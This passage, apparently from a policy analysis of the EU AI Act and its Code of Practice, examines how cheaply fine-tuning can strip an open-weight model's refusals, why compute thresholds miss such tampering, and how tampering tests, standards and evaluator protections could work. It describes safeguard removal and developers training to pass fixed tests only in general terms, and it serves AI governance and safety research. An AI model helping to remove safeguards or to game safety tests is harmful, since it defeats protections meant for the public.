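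Long attacks also fall far below the limit. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens and later fine-tuned them on 305 million. If computing rises in proportion to the amount of text, the fine-tuning used about 0.06% of the original computing, and the limit is 600 times higher. Weight editing would use very little computing by comparison.

The amount of computing used to modify a model is a reasonable guide to how much new skill the modifier might have added, but a poor guide to whether they removed its safeguards. Someone who strips out a model's refusals could greatly increase its systemic risk, and so seem to meet the general test, while using almost no computing. PPC Land describes the limit as indicative, which might leave the European Commission room to act then. But the Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances,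 "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computing.

Suppose a company publishes a model, someone else removes its refusals for $500 and uploads the result, and a third person uses it to cause harm. Under this guidance, the person who removed the refusals has none of the duties that the Act places on model providers. Other laws, such as criminal law, may still apply if the authorities can identify that person and have jurisdiction. That may be difficult because open-weight models often go through several rounds of modification in different countries, as Casper and colleagues point out. They report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

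Several modifiers could also make a large change together. If four people in turn each used a quarter as much computing as the original developer, their combined total would equal the developer's. None would pass the limit if the Commission counted them separately.

The original company is therefore the main party that has to think about tampering in advance. It makes sense to give the company this duty because it knows the model best and can still decide not to publish the weights. But a company outside the code may not have run a tampering test.

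Lowering the limit enough to cover a $500 attack would also cover a great many harmless projects. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records may use more computing than someone removing refusals. The Commission could instead base a rule on what the modifier does, giving some duties to anyone who knowingly publishes a systemic-risk model with its safeguards removed, whatever the removal cost. Anonymous uploaders might ignore such a rule, but it would cover companies that offer these models openly.

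Anyone who passes the limit has duties only for the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* adds that someone who modifies a model with systemic risk past that limit must meet all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission.

The original company keeps its duties when it retrains its own model. Orrick explains that later development by the same company counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computing it uses. Under the code, a signatory must update its risk assessment before releasing a version whose capabilities have materially changed. A signatory that improved a model's hacking ability as much as Moonshot says it improved K3's would clearly have to update its assessment.

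### Using a tampering result

Under the code, companies deciding whether to release a model should set risk levels based on its capabilities and add a safety margin for weak elicitation and for safeguards that people might remove. As an invented example, suppose a company considers a score of 60% or more on some test unacceptable and uses a margin of 10 points. A model that scores 35% as released and 52% after tampering looks safe on the first score, but adding the margin to the second gives 62%, which is over the limit. The company shouldn't publish the weights unless it reduces the risk. For a closed model, it might reasonably rely more on the score before tampering if it can keep the weights secure and doesn't allow fine-tuning.

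Tampering results can also help keep a safety case up to date. The Code of Practice by Samwald and colleagues requires signatories to explain in a report to the AI Office why a model's risk is acceptable, and to list foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail. A company could list the condition that someone can restore the model's hazardous knowledge for less than $50,000. If outsiders then published an attack that did this for $500, the company would have to reconsider its explanation. Signatories must also update the report when better evaluation methods cast serious doubt on their earlier tests.

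In a liability claim, a tampering result published before the harm could help show that the developer should have foreseen the misuse. The claimant would usually also have to show that the model contributed to the harm and that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The developer might cite the retests of TAR and RepNoise as evidence that no good safeguard existed. The claimant could reply that the developer could have kept the weights private. Claimants may struggle to get the developer's own test results, because the full report goes to the AI Office under confidentiality rules and the public gets at most a summary.

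The code requires the best current methods rather than a fixed test. Testing can therefore keep up with research, but people can disagree about which methods are good enough. A technical standard could settle that by naming the attacks, the budget and the passing score, but developers would then have a reason to train for those attacks. For example, the Booster defence would probably have passed a standard built on the weakened attack from the TamperBench experiments, even though the full-strength attack broke it.

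A standard could make the kinds of attack and the budget public while keeping some of the data and settings secret and changing them regularly. The Commission's power to switch off a company's logs would help protect such a test. Under the code, companies must not store or analyse outside evaluators' prompts and answers without permission. Evaluators could give the secret data and settings to the AI Office so that it can check the results. With an open-weight model, evaluators can run everything on their own computers, so the developer never has to see the test.

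### Protection for researchers

After releasing a model, the code's signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. They must not retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing their findings. In return, the evaluators must follow rules such as not deliberately disrupting the service or using their access in ways that seriously endanger the public.

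These promises bind only companies that have signed, and the code doesn't give researchers a way to enforce them. It is unclear whether they protect someone who downloads a model and fine-tunes it. The code counts publishing the weights as a way to give evaluators access, so that person could argue that the promises apply. Someone who also uploaded the model without its safeguards would have a much weaker case, because the upload could put the public at risk.

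"Independent" is another term that could cause disputes. The code requires evaluators to have no financial dependence on the company but doesn't specify whether a fee for the evaluation counts. The Commission's rules for its own experts are more concrete, requiring it to consider shared ownership, staff and resources, as well as any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

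Those experts can get much deeper access than the code guarantees, but they must keep business secrets and other sensitive information confidential. The code's evaluators have more freedom to publish. A company can normally delay publication of their findings for no more than 30 business days after learning of them, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would make the danger materially worse.

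Thirty business days is about six weeks. If a company launched a model as a service and released the weights two weeks later, it could hold back an evaluator's warning until about a month after the weights came out. For open-weight releases, the limit on publishing should end before the weights come out, or the company should postpone the release until the evaluators can publish.
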